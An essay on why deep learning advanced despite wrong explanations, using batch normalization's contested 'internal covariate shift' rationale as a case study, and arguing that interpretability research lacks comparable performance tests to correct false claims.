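# Why deep learning progressed despite wrong explanations, and why interpretability may not

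## The argument from deep learning's success, and the reply

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers on data. It produced modern image classifiers and language models, but for much of its history its practitioners poorly understood why their methods worked. Mechanistic interpretability is a smaller, younger field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in this field disagree about how careful they need to be at this stage, and the history of deep learning is relevant to that disagreement but easy to misinterpret.

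### Training, testing and looking inside

A neural network is, mathematically, a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Large language models have many billions of them. An input (the pixels of a photograph, say, or a text turned into numbers) goes through layer after layer, and each layer multiplies what it receives by weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Training means finding weights that make the formula useful. Researchers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the wanted ones, and run a batch of examples through the network. An optimization algorithm then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly that way:

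θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss on the current batch, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. After enough repetitions the network may classify photographs very well, even though nobody has written down a rule for recognizing a dog.

A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare splits the problem into three questions: whether any setting of the weights fits the data, whether optimization can find such a setting, and whether the resulting network does well on data it has not seen. A performance test, which measures how well a trained system does a task, can answer the third. In the simplest kind, researchers set aside some labelled photographs before training and later count how many the network gets right. A benchmark is a fixed test that a whole community uses to compare systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,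 could serve as the benchmark for image recognition because people had labelled the photographs without consulting the network under test. Their labels gave researchers ground truth, which is knowledge of the right answer that does not depend on the method being tested.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network reaches its answers, which accuracy on ImageNet doesn't measure. Because networks learn their capabilities instead of having engineers design them, as in ordinary software, there is no blueprint to consult. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets a high goal of completely specifying the computation, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode.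 In small cases researchers have come fairly close. One network learned to add numbers modulo 113 (as a clock adds hours, but with 113 positions, so that 100 + 20 gives 7). Researchers found that it turns each number into angles and combines them with the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Much interpretability work starts from activations, the numbers or vectors that a unit or layer produces for a given input. In the image classifier InceptionV1, some units have a high activation wherever the picture contains a curve of a certain orientation. To find out whether activations carry information about a property, researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect that property from the activations. The favourite example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves alone. Probes on its activations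 could recover the position on the board. Zach Furman, in the comments gathered as *All of Zach Furman's Comments + Replies*, points out that the probe might have been computing the position itself, from information that the network never used. The experimenters therefore also intervened on the activations to check that the network's predictions depended on them. A later analysis, linked in a reply to Furman, found a bag of heuristics in this network rather than a clean algorithm, so researchers have already had to revise their explanation of it once.

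A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim carries out a particular computation. Given the words "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to", a language model tends to continue with "Ann". In 2022 researchers traced this behaviour in a small model to a circuit of attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, puts the number of heads in the circuit at more than two dozen. According to Michael Hanna, researchers usually check such a claim by removing or overwriting ("ablating") everything outside the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour survives.

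Many individual units in a network respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting the network one unit at a time is unpromising. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the first network's activations using a few features from a large set, hoping that each feature will have one meaning. In October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that an SAE had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites a feature for "God" in a model with 512 neurons. It also describes how the excitement of that period had turned to confusion by 2024 or 2025.

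### The argument in premises

The argument from deep learning's success runs roughly as follows:

1. Deep learning advanced through quick trials, and the explanations that came with its methods were often weak.
2. Where those explanations turned out to be wrong, this did little harm. The methods went on working, and better explanations came later.
3. Interpretability is now young in the way that deep learning was.
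4. So interpretability, too, can be careless now and tidy up later.

The easiest claim to support is that deep learning advanced through quick trials with weak explanations. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that modern AI has progressed largely through performance-driven iteration and "alchemical" experimentation, whereas other technologies typically grew out of theoretical understanding. It is harder to show that the wrong explanations did little harm, because the field might have succeeded sooner with better ones.

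Interpretability's own practitioners readily agree that the field is young. Nanda (2025), who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls it a young and rapidly evolving field in which research can often feel messy (*How I Think About My Research Process*). The post *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* draws on the idea, from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that research in a field without agreed concepts and standards amounts to gathering facts more or less at random. (One can argue instead that interpretability has already had paradigms and is now outgrowing them.) But youth alone does little to support the argument. Premise 3 has to mean that interpretability resembles early deep learning in whatever respect kept deep learning's wrong explanations harmless. The argument does not specify that respect. I take this to be its weak point, and the reply targets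 it.

### Who defends it

No researcher seems to have published the whole argument, including its conclusion, as their own view. The closest published version is in Christopher Potts's discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), which reports objections to interpretability that he often hears. One is that AI is engineering and that engineers go by results. The moderate version holds that, at this early stage, gathering evidence "in a messy fashion" is more efficient than stopping to look for deeper theories. These sceptics are talking about AI research as a whole, and they use the point to doubt that interpretability is worth much effort, not to excuse loose work within it. Potts rejects their view, comparing the claim that AI can do without scientific theories to epidemiologists saying that they don't need genetics. He wants interpretability to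 remain "creative, chaotic", but he asks for deeper theoretical work alongside the wild experiments.

Several people defend speed or informality under their own names, but the details of each defence count against carelessness. The most developed defence is *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note by Olah and Jermyn that Anthropic published in March 2024. They argue that researchers trained in mature disciplines bring the wrong instincts to a field where even the most basic abstractions are in dispute. Such researchers measure a metric rigorously but never establish that it tracks the property they care about. Olah and Jermyn report that their own team was misled by summary statistics that made one variant of SAE training look promising, and saw the mistake only when people inspected the features by eye. They want demanding qualitative inspection in place of premature metrics. They suggest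 that a qualitative finding deserves trust when it has more structure than noise or the measuring procedure could have produced, as the cells that Hooke saw under his microscope did. They add that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself when judging findings this way.

Nanda's advice to move fast comes with a similar warning. In *My Research Process* (2025), he tells researchers that many of their insights will be false by default and that they must actively work at being sceptical or risk doing worthless research. He allows a loose phase of exploration whose only purpose is to gain information, but the next phase is to find enough evidence for a few key hypotheses. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also work loosely first and tidy up later, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, they aim to keep the loose phase to two weeks. After that they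 look for a proxy task, an objective task that measures progress towards a goal they cannot yet measure directly, and if they find none they move on.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says that interpretability must move fast. His reason is that AI as a whole is ahead of interpretability and advancing very quickly, and he wants interpretability to mature in time to matter. This argument doesn't depend on how deep learning progressed, and one could accept it and still think that false results would waste the little time available.

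### Furman's reply

Zach Furman aims the reply at researchers' habits, so it has a target even if hardly anyone asserts the conclusion. He complains that interpretability researchers adopt the working style of mainstream machine learning without noticing what that style relies on. He posted the reply as a short note on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2025, probably between early July and early September.

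Researchers who work on capabilities (making systems better at tasks) have public, quantitative benchmarks that tie their work to ground truth. Furman names ImageNet, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Someone with a bad idea trains a model, gets a poor score and drops the idea. Because this filter is so strict, capabilities researchers can move quickly, rely on weak statistics and still converge on something useful. There is no such benchmark for claims to understand a network's internals, so researchers who work the same way there will go on believing things that a benchmark would have refuted.

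Furman thinks this has already happened more than once, with saliency maps (pictures that highlight which parts of an image supposedly mattered to a classifier), the study of single neurons, and SAEs. He says each drew great enthusiasm, then stalled when follow-up work showed that the insight was mostly noise, was easy to fake, or held only in hand-picked settings. He calls the risk one of negative progress, since other people then have to spend time debunking the work. He also cites a study in which neuroscientists' standard techniques, applied to a fully understood microprocessor, gave plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. A modest precaution is for researchers to ask, before publishing, where they could be fooling themselves and which concrete test would show it.

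He qualifies all this heavily. He says his judgement of the three techniques may be a bit harsh, since SAEs may still hold some promise and the study of neurons has its place. He does not claim to know what should be used in place of the benchmark. Borrowing standards from physics or neuroscience seems to him a sensible default, but he expects reasonable researchers to disagree. He also does not say how much caution is enough, and remarks that everybody thinks people who go faster are reckless and people who go slower worry needlessly. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from networks with known circuits. When one of its makers proposed such networks as a test, Furman welcomed the idea but doubted that anyone could trust the scores the way people trust capabilities benchmarks.

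So the claim is narrower than "interpretability has no tests", because some tests exist. The essay *Zoom In*, which introduced circuits, argued that claims about them are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. But such claims cover only tiny pieces of a network.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post that gives its author's own views and not OpenAI's, disagrees most sharply with Furman's contrast. It argues that the attempt to understand networks fully has surprisingly good feedback loops. It grants that nobody has a fully precise definition of full understanding, but nobody has one of artificial general intelligence either, and capabilities research still moved very fast with imperfect metrics. One metric it proposes is to replace a network's activations with ones simulated from the human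 explanation and see whether performance drops. I think this weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. An ImageNet score counts correct labels, which are what the builder of a classifier wanted, whereas a score for an explanation measures something that should accompany understanding, and somebody has to show that it does. (Predicting the network's outputs cannot be enough, since anyone can do that perfectly by running the network.) The post also concedes that the strongest metrics its author can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. It argues that the field should value rigour much more, so it does not support being careless now.

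### A method and its rationale

When researchers say that a deep learning technique rested on a mistake, they may mean that its method was wrong or that its rationale was. The method is a procedure that people can use without knowing why it works, and the rationale is the explanation they offer for why it works. Batch normalization is the standard example. Its method is to add a layer that rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. The original rationale was that this reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs while earlier layers are still training. In the ACM Queue column *Research for Practice*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt use this rationale to illustrate speculation presented as explanation, and complain that the original paper gives no way to measure the shift.

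To test the method, an engineer trains one network with the layer and one without it and compares the results. The comparison doesn't depend on what the inventors believed. Premise 2 leaves out this fact. To the extent that a wrong rationale did little harm, it was because engineers could discard the rationale and keep the layer.

Interpretability also has methods with rationales. Training an SAE, for example, is a method that rests partly on the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations. If that hypothesis fails, the method might still turn out to be useful, as batch normalization did. But interpretability methods produce explanations, such as that a certain feature stands for God or that certain attention heads pick out the right name. A researcher who discards a false explanation may understand the network no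 better than before, whereas an engineer who discards a false rationale still has a working network.

This does not hold for everything that interpretability researchers make. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has become "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that he thinks actually works. When a company uses a probe to flag dangerous requests, people can label a sample of requests and count the probe's mistakes, so it hardly matters whether anyone can correctly explain why the probe works. If the company also says that the probe shows what the network believes, that is a claim about the network's internals, which the count of mistakes does not test.

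## Batch normalization: a method that worked and a rationale that failed

Batch normalization provides much of the evidence for the claim that wrong rationales did deep learning little harm. The layer is a few lines of arithmetic, and researchers eventually tested its rationale separately from the layer, so we can say fairly precisely which part failed.

### What the layer does

Take a single unit in a network and the activations x₁, …, xₘ that it produces for the m examples in a batch. The layer computes their mean μ and their variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and then, for each example i,

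x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γ x̂ᵢ + β

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Training sets the numbers γ and β along with the weights.

Suppose a batch has four examples, with activations 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5. Subtracting it gives −3, −1, 1 and 3, whose squares add up to 20, so the variance is 20/4 = 5. Dividing each difference by √5 ≈ 2.24 gives about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the original values worked better for the network, training can set γ to √5 and β to 5, which restores 2, 4, 6 and 8.

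Multiplying the activations by ten gives 20, 40, 60 and 80, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 500. The distances from the mean are ten times as large, but so is the divisor (√500 ≈ 22.4), so the outputs are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 100 to every activation also leaves the outputs unchanged. The layer cancels any change that earlier layers make to the overall level or scale of this unit's activations across the batch.

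A drawback is that the output for one example depends on the other examples in the batch. If the 8 were 28, the first example would get −0.76 instead of −1.34, although its own activation would still be 2. In a finished product, the label of one photograph should not depend on which others arrive at the same moment, so after training, engineers switch to a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data.

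### What Ioffe and Szegedy claimed

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed the layer as a remedy for the shifting inputs that they called internal covariate shift. Their argument extends something that researchers already believed about whole networks. A learning system does worse when the distribution of its inputs changes, and a network trains faster if its inputs have zero mean and unit variance. Now cut a network in two, so that the loss is

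ℓ = F₂(F₁(u, Θ₁), Θ₂)

where u is the input and Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the weights of the lower and upper parts. A training step on Θ₂ is exactly the step one would take if F₂ were a network on its own and the output of F₁ were its data. So a stable input distribution should help F₂ just as it helps a whole network. But training changes Θ₁ at the same time, and the upper part has to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy had a more specific worry about sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large positive or negative inputs. If the inputs drift into the flat regions, the gradient nearly vanishes and learning slows down.

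They also showed that the layer's output does not depend on the scale of the weights before it, and argued that this permits a higher learning rate (the usual name for the step size η). They found that making each example's output depend on the rest of its batch reduces overfitting. They left the layer's precise effect on gradients to further study. Their main explanation was still the shift, which is named in the paper's title.

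The performance figures come from ImageNet. Ioffe and Szegedy started from a version of the Inception classifier that reached 72.2% accuracy, and counted the training steps each variant needed to match that accuracy.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception without the layer | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Layer added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
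| Layer, 5 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Layer, 30 times the learning rate, other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| Layer, 5 times the learning rate, other changes, sigmoid units | not reached | 69.8% |

The 14-fold speed-up in the abstract comes from a network trained at five times the original learning rate. Ioffe and Szegedy had also removed dropout (a technique against overfitting) from that network, weakened another such technique, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and distorted the images less. Adding the layer alone made training a little over two times faster. That comparison somewhat understates the layer's benefit, because the original network could not train at the higher learning rate; its weights grew until they overflowed. The original network also learned nothing with sigmoid units, staying at the one-in-a-thousand accuracy of guessing.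 An ensemble of six normalized networks reduced the top-5 error (how often the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) to 4.9%, the best published result at the time.

The evidence for the rationale was much thinner. Ioffe and Szegedy trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with batch normalization and one without, and plotted how the distribution of inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer changed during training. The distribution was much steadier in the network with batch normalization, which also scored better. But batch normalization directly sets the mean and variance, up to the learned γ and β, so we would expect a steadier distribution whatever the reason for the better score. The experiment did not vary the shift in distribution while leaving batch normalization's other effects in place.

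### A term without a measure

Engineers adopted the layer within about a year, and IEEE's *Batch normalization* describes it as still standard in convolutional networks, the usual design for images. The rationale spread with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and offers a new method for addressing it without batch statistics.

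Ali Rahimi brought the case to wider attention in 2017, when he compared machine learning to alchemy in a talk accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference. According to ShortScience, a site that collects summaries of papers, batch normalization was one of his central examples because the explanation people gave for it was less rigorous than one might hope.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argue in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that the claim that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift is too vague to be true or false, because it came with no measure of the shift. Later papers still repeated the explanation as fact, including one they quote that calls it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to optimize. They also object to the term "internal covariate shift". Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while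 the relation between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. There is little reason to expect p(y|x) to stay the same inside a network, where new weights in the lower layers can change which pattern of activations corresponds to a picture of a dog.

*Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that "internal covariate shift" is so vague that it is hard to falsify. It does not deny that the shift exists, but argues that one can explain batch normalization's success without it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) partly defends the original paper, saying that its explanation deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims that machine learning papers make every year. This is probably fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, but it is less reassuring about the field, because the benchmarks that decided which methods survived evidently did not filter out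 those claims.

### Testing the rationale

Anyone who wanted to test the rationale first had to say what it meant. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tried two definitions, and the rationale failed under both. (A blog post from the week after the preprint came out, *Reading notes / survey of three papers related to Batch Normalization* (2018), gives the title with a blunter ending: "No, It Is Not About Internal Covariate Shift".)

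They first trained two versions of a VGG network, a fairly simple image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The version with batch normalization trained clearly faster and reached 83% accuracy on test images, compared with 80% for the version without it. They then plotted a layer's inputs during training, much as Ioffe and Szegedy had done, and found hardly any difference in stability between the two networks.

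If batch normalization helps by keeping the distribution of activations stable, making that distribution unstable should remove the benefit. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by multiplying every activation by a random factor and adding a random offset right after each normalization layer. They drew the factors and offsets from new distributions at every training step, so the mean and variance that the layer had just fixed kept changing. The activations became less stable than in a network without normalization, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the unnormalized one.

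When they added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network, it did not train at all. In a normalized network, the next normalization layer largely cancels an offset that is roughly the same for the whole batch, as with the 100 in the example above, so the noisy normalized network had a protection that the unnormalized one lacked. But the original rationale is about the inputs to each layer's weights, and those inputs still kept jumping, so on that rationale the noisy normalized network should have trained badly.

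**A definition by gradients.** A defender could answer that the mean and variance were never the point, and that the real trouble is having to readjust. Santurkar and colleagues turned this into a definition too. For layer i at step t, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. Let G′ be the same gradient after all the earlier layers have made their update but layer i has not. The shift is then the size of the difference,

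‖G − G′‖

A network with two weights can illustrate this. It computes w₂w₁x, with input x = 1, desired output 1 and loss ½(w₂w₁ − 1)². With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2, and the gradient for w₂ is (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. The gradient for w₁ is (2 − 1) × 2 = 2, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves w₁ to 0.8. With w₂ still at 2, the gradient for w₂ is now (1.6 − 1) × 0.8 = 0.48, so the shift for w₂ is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. Training would have updated w₂ with the original gradient, which is about twice as large as the gradient after w₁ moved.

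If the rationale were right, batch normalization would bring G and G′ closer together. In the VGG networks, the difference between them was about as large with batch normalization as without it, or larger.

**Deep linear networks.** To rule out the non-linear functions and the random choice of batches as causes, they repeated the measurement on stacks of 25 linear layers, trained on all 1,000 examples at once. Such a stack can compute only what a single matrix can, but it is harder to train. The result was starker. Without normalization, G and G′ were almost identical throughout training. With it, they were nearly uncorrelated, yet the normalized network reached a much lower loss. The low shift of the unnormalized networks doesn't show much, since the earlier layers of a network that learns slowly hardly change, which leaves the later layers little to readjust to. But the normalized network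 trained well with a large shift, which is itself evidence against the view that it trained well because the shift was small.

**Other normalizations.** Finally, they divided by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants do not control the variance and left the distributions less stable than in unnormalized networks, but they performed about as well as batch normalization. In the linear networks, the variant that used the average absolute value performed better.

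### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues also proposed a replacement explanation. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in steps, each based on the gradient, or slope, of the loss at the current weights. A long step is safe only if the gradient stays about the same along the way. They argue that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change more slowly as the weights change. Training can then take longer steps by using a higher learning rate.

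To measure the smoothness of the loss landscape, the researchers paused training at various points, moved different distances along the gradient, and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times as much in the unnormalized network as in the normalized one. The other normalization methods smoothed the landscape about as well as batch normalization, which fits their good performance.

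There is also a theorem. Write ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's m activations in a batch, and ∇L̂ for the corresponding gradient once someone inserts a normalization layer after that unit. Then

‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · ( ‖∇L‖² − (1/m)⟨1, ∇L⟩² − (1/m)⟨∇L, ŷ⟩² )

where 1 is a vector of m ones, ŷ holds the normalized activations and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. The two subtracted terms correspond to the two things that the layer ignores. Raising all the activations together has no effect on the output, so that part of the gradient drops out, and stretching them all away from their mean has no effect either. For a batch of four and a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1), which would push every activation the same way, the bracket is 4 − 16/4 = 0.

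The theorem is narrower than the experiments, covering only one added layer at one moment of training. It also depends on the factor γ²/σ², which shrinks the gradient only where the activations' standard deviation σ exceeds the learned scale γ. Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice, but they observed this in the networks they trained and did not prove it. They also suggest that the layer's success might be "somewhat serendipitous", since nobody had designed it for smoothness.

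### The replacement is disputed as well

The smoothness account is better supported than the one it replaced, but it has not settled the matter. *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond* (2024) begins by questioning whether smoothness is enough to explain what batch normalization does. Two versions of the same textbook chapter now give different explanations. *Dive into Deep Learning* cites a smoother landscape, whereas Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* cites the way the scale of signals and gradients drifts with depth. For instance, each sigmoid layer shrinks the gradient by a factor of at least four, so four layers leave at most 1/256 of it, and the early layers barely learn.

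Another family of explanations starts from the invariance to scale. Multiplying a unit's weights by ten does not change its normalized output, so only the direction of the weight vector w matters, and the learned number γ sets the scale that the length of w would otherwise set. This separates length from direction. Santurkar and colleagues cite work by Kohler and others proving that, in some simple settings, algorithms converge much faster when they optimize length and direction separately.

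The same invariance makes the step size adjust itself. Ioffe and Szegedy had already shown that weights a times as long receive a gradient 1/a as large. A smaller step on a longer vector turns it by a smaller angle, so the direction changes only 1/a² as much. The learning rate that counts is therefore not η but roughly η/‖w‖². Moreover, since the loss does not depend on the length of w, the gradient g has no component along w. Each step goes off at a right angle, and by Pythagoras

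‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Steps that are too large quickly lengthen w, which shrinks the steps that follow. This partly corrects for a learning rate that is too high.

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models*, asked whether this mechanism could produce the sudden jumps in loss that sometimes interrupt the training of large models after a long calm stretch. The gradient for w is also proportional to the learned scale, so steps can grow with that scale. For linear regression on suitably prepared data, they prove that no such jump occurs if η/‖w‖² lies below a certain threshold. Within a range above a higher threshold, the weights approach the right direction for a while and then start to turn away from it. The turning lengthens w, which lowers the effective learning rate again, and the instability corrects itself. Gao and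 colleagues stress that this is a stylized model, not a general account of loss spikes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple view that normalization just makes training more stable.

Research on the "edge of stability" also complicates the smoothness account. The sharpness S of the loss surface is its curvature in the most curved direction. On a bowl-shaped surface with curvature S, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηS, so gradient descent settles at the bottom only if S is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In successful training, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and hovers there. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimization algorithms over a very wide range of learning rates and found that the sharpness rises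 to this limit at high learning rates but falls at low ones.

If normalized networks behave in the same way, then the learning rate partly determines the smoothness measured during training. Santurkar and colleagues reason that a smoother surface permits larger steps, but at the edge of stability, larger steps also keep training in regions of lower curvature. This effect cannot explain everything they measured, because their VGG networks used the same default learning rate of 0.1 with and without the layer. But it makes it harder to tell whether smoothness allows larger steps or results from them. They also suggest that batch normalization may lead training to flatter minima, which many researchers associate with better performance on new data, but they leave this to future work.

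### Defenders and survivors

The original rationale still has defenders. Awais and colleagues built a normalization scheme that has the properties cited in rival explanations but does not reduce the shift. They report that it performs poorly, and conclude that reducing the shift matters after all. This is the right kind of experiment, and its result supports the original rationale, unlike that of the noise test. The two results are not quite contradictory, because the experiments used different networks and measured the shift differently, but they leave the question open. Huang and Yu (2020), in *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, still aimed to control the shift and supplied the missing measure, the earth mover's distance (roughly, how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other). They concede that it is unknown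 whether batch normalization reduces the shift, because batch normalization controls only the mean and the variance.

Elsewhere, the old explanation still appears beside the new one. *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies*, a paper on detecting COVID-19 in lung ultrasound images, lists a smoother objective and a smaller "internal covariance shift" as separate advantages of batch normalization, and nothing in the work depends on which explanation is true.

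In 2025 Ioffe and Szegedy received the Test of Time Award from ICML, another of the field's main conferences, for their 2015 paper. The recording of the award talk, ICML's *Batch Normalization* (2025), is subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to Conference Intel's summary of the talk, *Batch Normalization* (2025), Ioffe revisited the original motivation in light of later research.

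Engineers have also been testing how well networks work without normalization layers. In *Normalization Is Dead, Long Live Normalization!*, Hoedt, Hochreiter and Klambauer (2022) ask how free of normalization such networks really are, looking at image networks that others had trained successfully without it. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues reported that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can match their normalized counterparts if a simple squashing function replaces the normalization layers. Transformers normally use a method related to batch normalization that works within a single example, so this result doesn't directly address the dispute about batches. But it does count against any explanation that requires computing means and variances.

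### How wrong was it?

The rationale combines three claims, some better supported than others. The first is that the distribution of a layer's inputs changes during training, which is true and which no critic denies. The second is that batch normalization reduces this change, which is doubtful and depends on the measure. It reduced the change in the digit network of 2015 but hardly did so in the VGG network of 2018, and by the gradient measure the change often grew. The third claim, and the one that mattered, is that this reduction is why training improves. The noise experiment counts heavily against it. It is fair to call this last claim wrong if it refers to the stability of means and variances in networks of the kind that Santurkar and colleagues trained. The claim has not been refuted for other kinds of shift, such as the one Huang and Yu describe, but it has yet to be shown that reducing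 such a shift explains the gain.

The ImageNet results could not show which explanation was right, because they fit internal covariate shift, smoothness and step sizes equally well. The original paper had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the 2018 experiments.

In the meantime, the rationale also influenced design choices. Ioffe and Szegedy put the layer before the non-linear function rather than after it because they expected the distribution to be more stable there, and *Normalization Propagation* based a whole method on the same idea. In both cases, though, researchers could still judge the result by testing its performance.

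Testing the rationale required a definition of the supposed cause, a way to disturb it while leaving the batch normalization layer in place, and researchers willing to spend time on a method that already worked. It also required something to measure. Santurkar and colleagues were fortunate that the rationale was meant to explain why networks trained better, because they could disturb the distributions and check the ordinary training curves. Explanations in interpretability are often about something else, such as what a feature represents, and researchers can't use training curves to test those.

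## What performance tests correct, and what they miss

Engineers kept batch normalization because of its measured effect on training, and they choose most changes to neural networks in a similar way. The argument from deep learning's success depends on this selection having been good enough to make bad explanations harmless, so it matters how reliable the selection was and what it selected for.

### How a change survives

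The gated linear unit, a small change to the transformer, got through the whole process with no rationale at all. A transformer contains blocks that apply a linear transformation to each word's vector, then a simple non-linear function σ, then another linear transformation. In 2020 Noam Shazeer tried replacing the first two of these steps with a product,

F₁(x) ⊙ σ(F₂(x))

where F₁ and F₂ are separate linear transformations of the same input x, and ⊙ multiplies their outputs number by number. Different choices of σ give variants with names such as SwiGLU and GeGLU.

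A plausible rationale has most influence when researchers are choosing which changes to try, because they have more ideas than computing time. They then compare networks trained with and without each change, and the rationale plays no part in that comparison, as was the case with batch normalization. Shazeer's variants predicted missing text better than the usual block and did better on many language-understanding tasks.

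Readers like to know why something works, so a rationale may matter again at publication, but a paper can do without one. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) offers no explanation for its results and attributes them to "divine benevolence".

Other teams then decide whether to try the change in their own systems. A good explanation may persuade them to try it, but can't alter what they measure. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) found that SwiGLU and GeGLU improved pretraining, fine-tuning and translation without slowing the network down. Shazeer co-wrote the paper, so the test was not independent, but developers elsewhere kept the change too. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats SwiGLU as part of the standard design, common to model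 families such as Llama and Qwen. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for SwiGLU's success as poorly understood.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose researchers propose 100 changes, of which 10 help and 90 do nothing, and a performance test passes 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones. On average, 8 helpful changes and 4.5 useless ones pass. More than a third of the changes that pass are useless, even though the test rejects 95% of useless changes, because the researchers proposed nine times as many useless changes as helpful ones.

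Now suppose another team independently tests the survivors, with the same error rates. That leaves 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 helpful changes and 0.05 × 4.5 ≈ 0.2 useless ones, so only about 3% of the remaining changes are useless. But the two rounds of testing have also rejected 3.6 of the 10 helpful changes.

Suppose that, in the same example, the inventors of 3 of the 10 helpful changes also explained correctly why they help. The other 97 rationales are all wrong, since nobody can correctly explain why a useless change helps. Helpful changes pass the tests at the same rate whether their rationales are right or wrong. After one test, 2.4 of the 12.5 changes that pass have a correct rationale, which is 19%. After two, it is 1.9 of 6.6, or 29%. Further tests can bring the share closer to 30% but never above it. Performance tests therefore remove many wrong rationales by removing changes that don't work,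 but 70% of the rationales for the helpful changes that remain are still wrong.

The fall from 4.5 useless changes to 0.2 also depends on the two tests being independent. If both teams compare the change with the same badly tuned baseline, a useless change that passed the first test because of that baseline will also pass the second. Suppose the baseline caused half of the 4.5 false passes. Then 2.25 useless changes from that half would pass the second test, plus about 0.1 from the other half. The total would be about 2.4, roughly ten times the 0.2 expected from independent tests.

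### Rankings that held

Researchers in image classification had good reason to worry that their test images were no longer independent of the systems being tested. For almost a decade, they had adjusted their systems, checked the scores on the same images and adjusted again. A system could in principle climb the rankings by fitting the peculiarities of those images.

To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr around the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers check them. They then used the new pictures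 to test classifiers from a decade of research.

Every classifier did worse, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. For the best ImageNet systems, the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order hardly changed. AlexNet, a famous early network, came 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet pictures. The system that had been first dropped to third and one that had been fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

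new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

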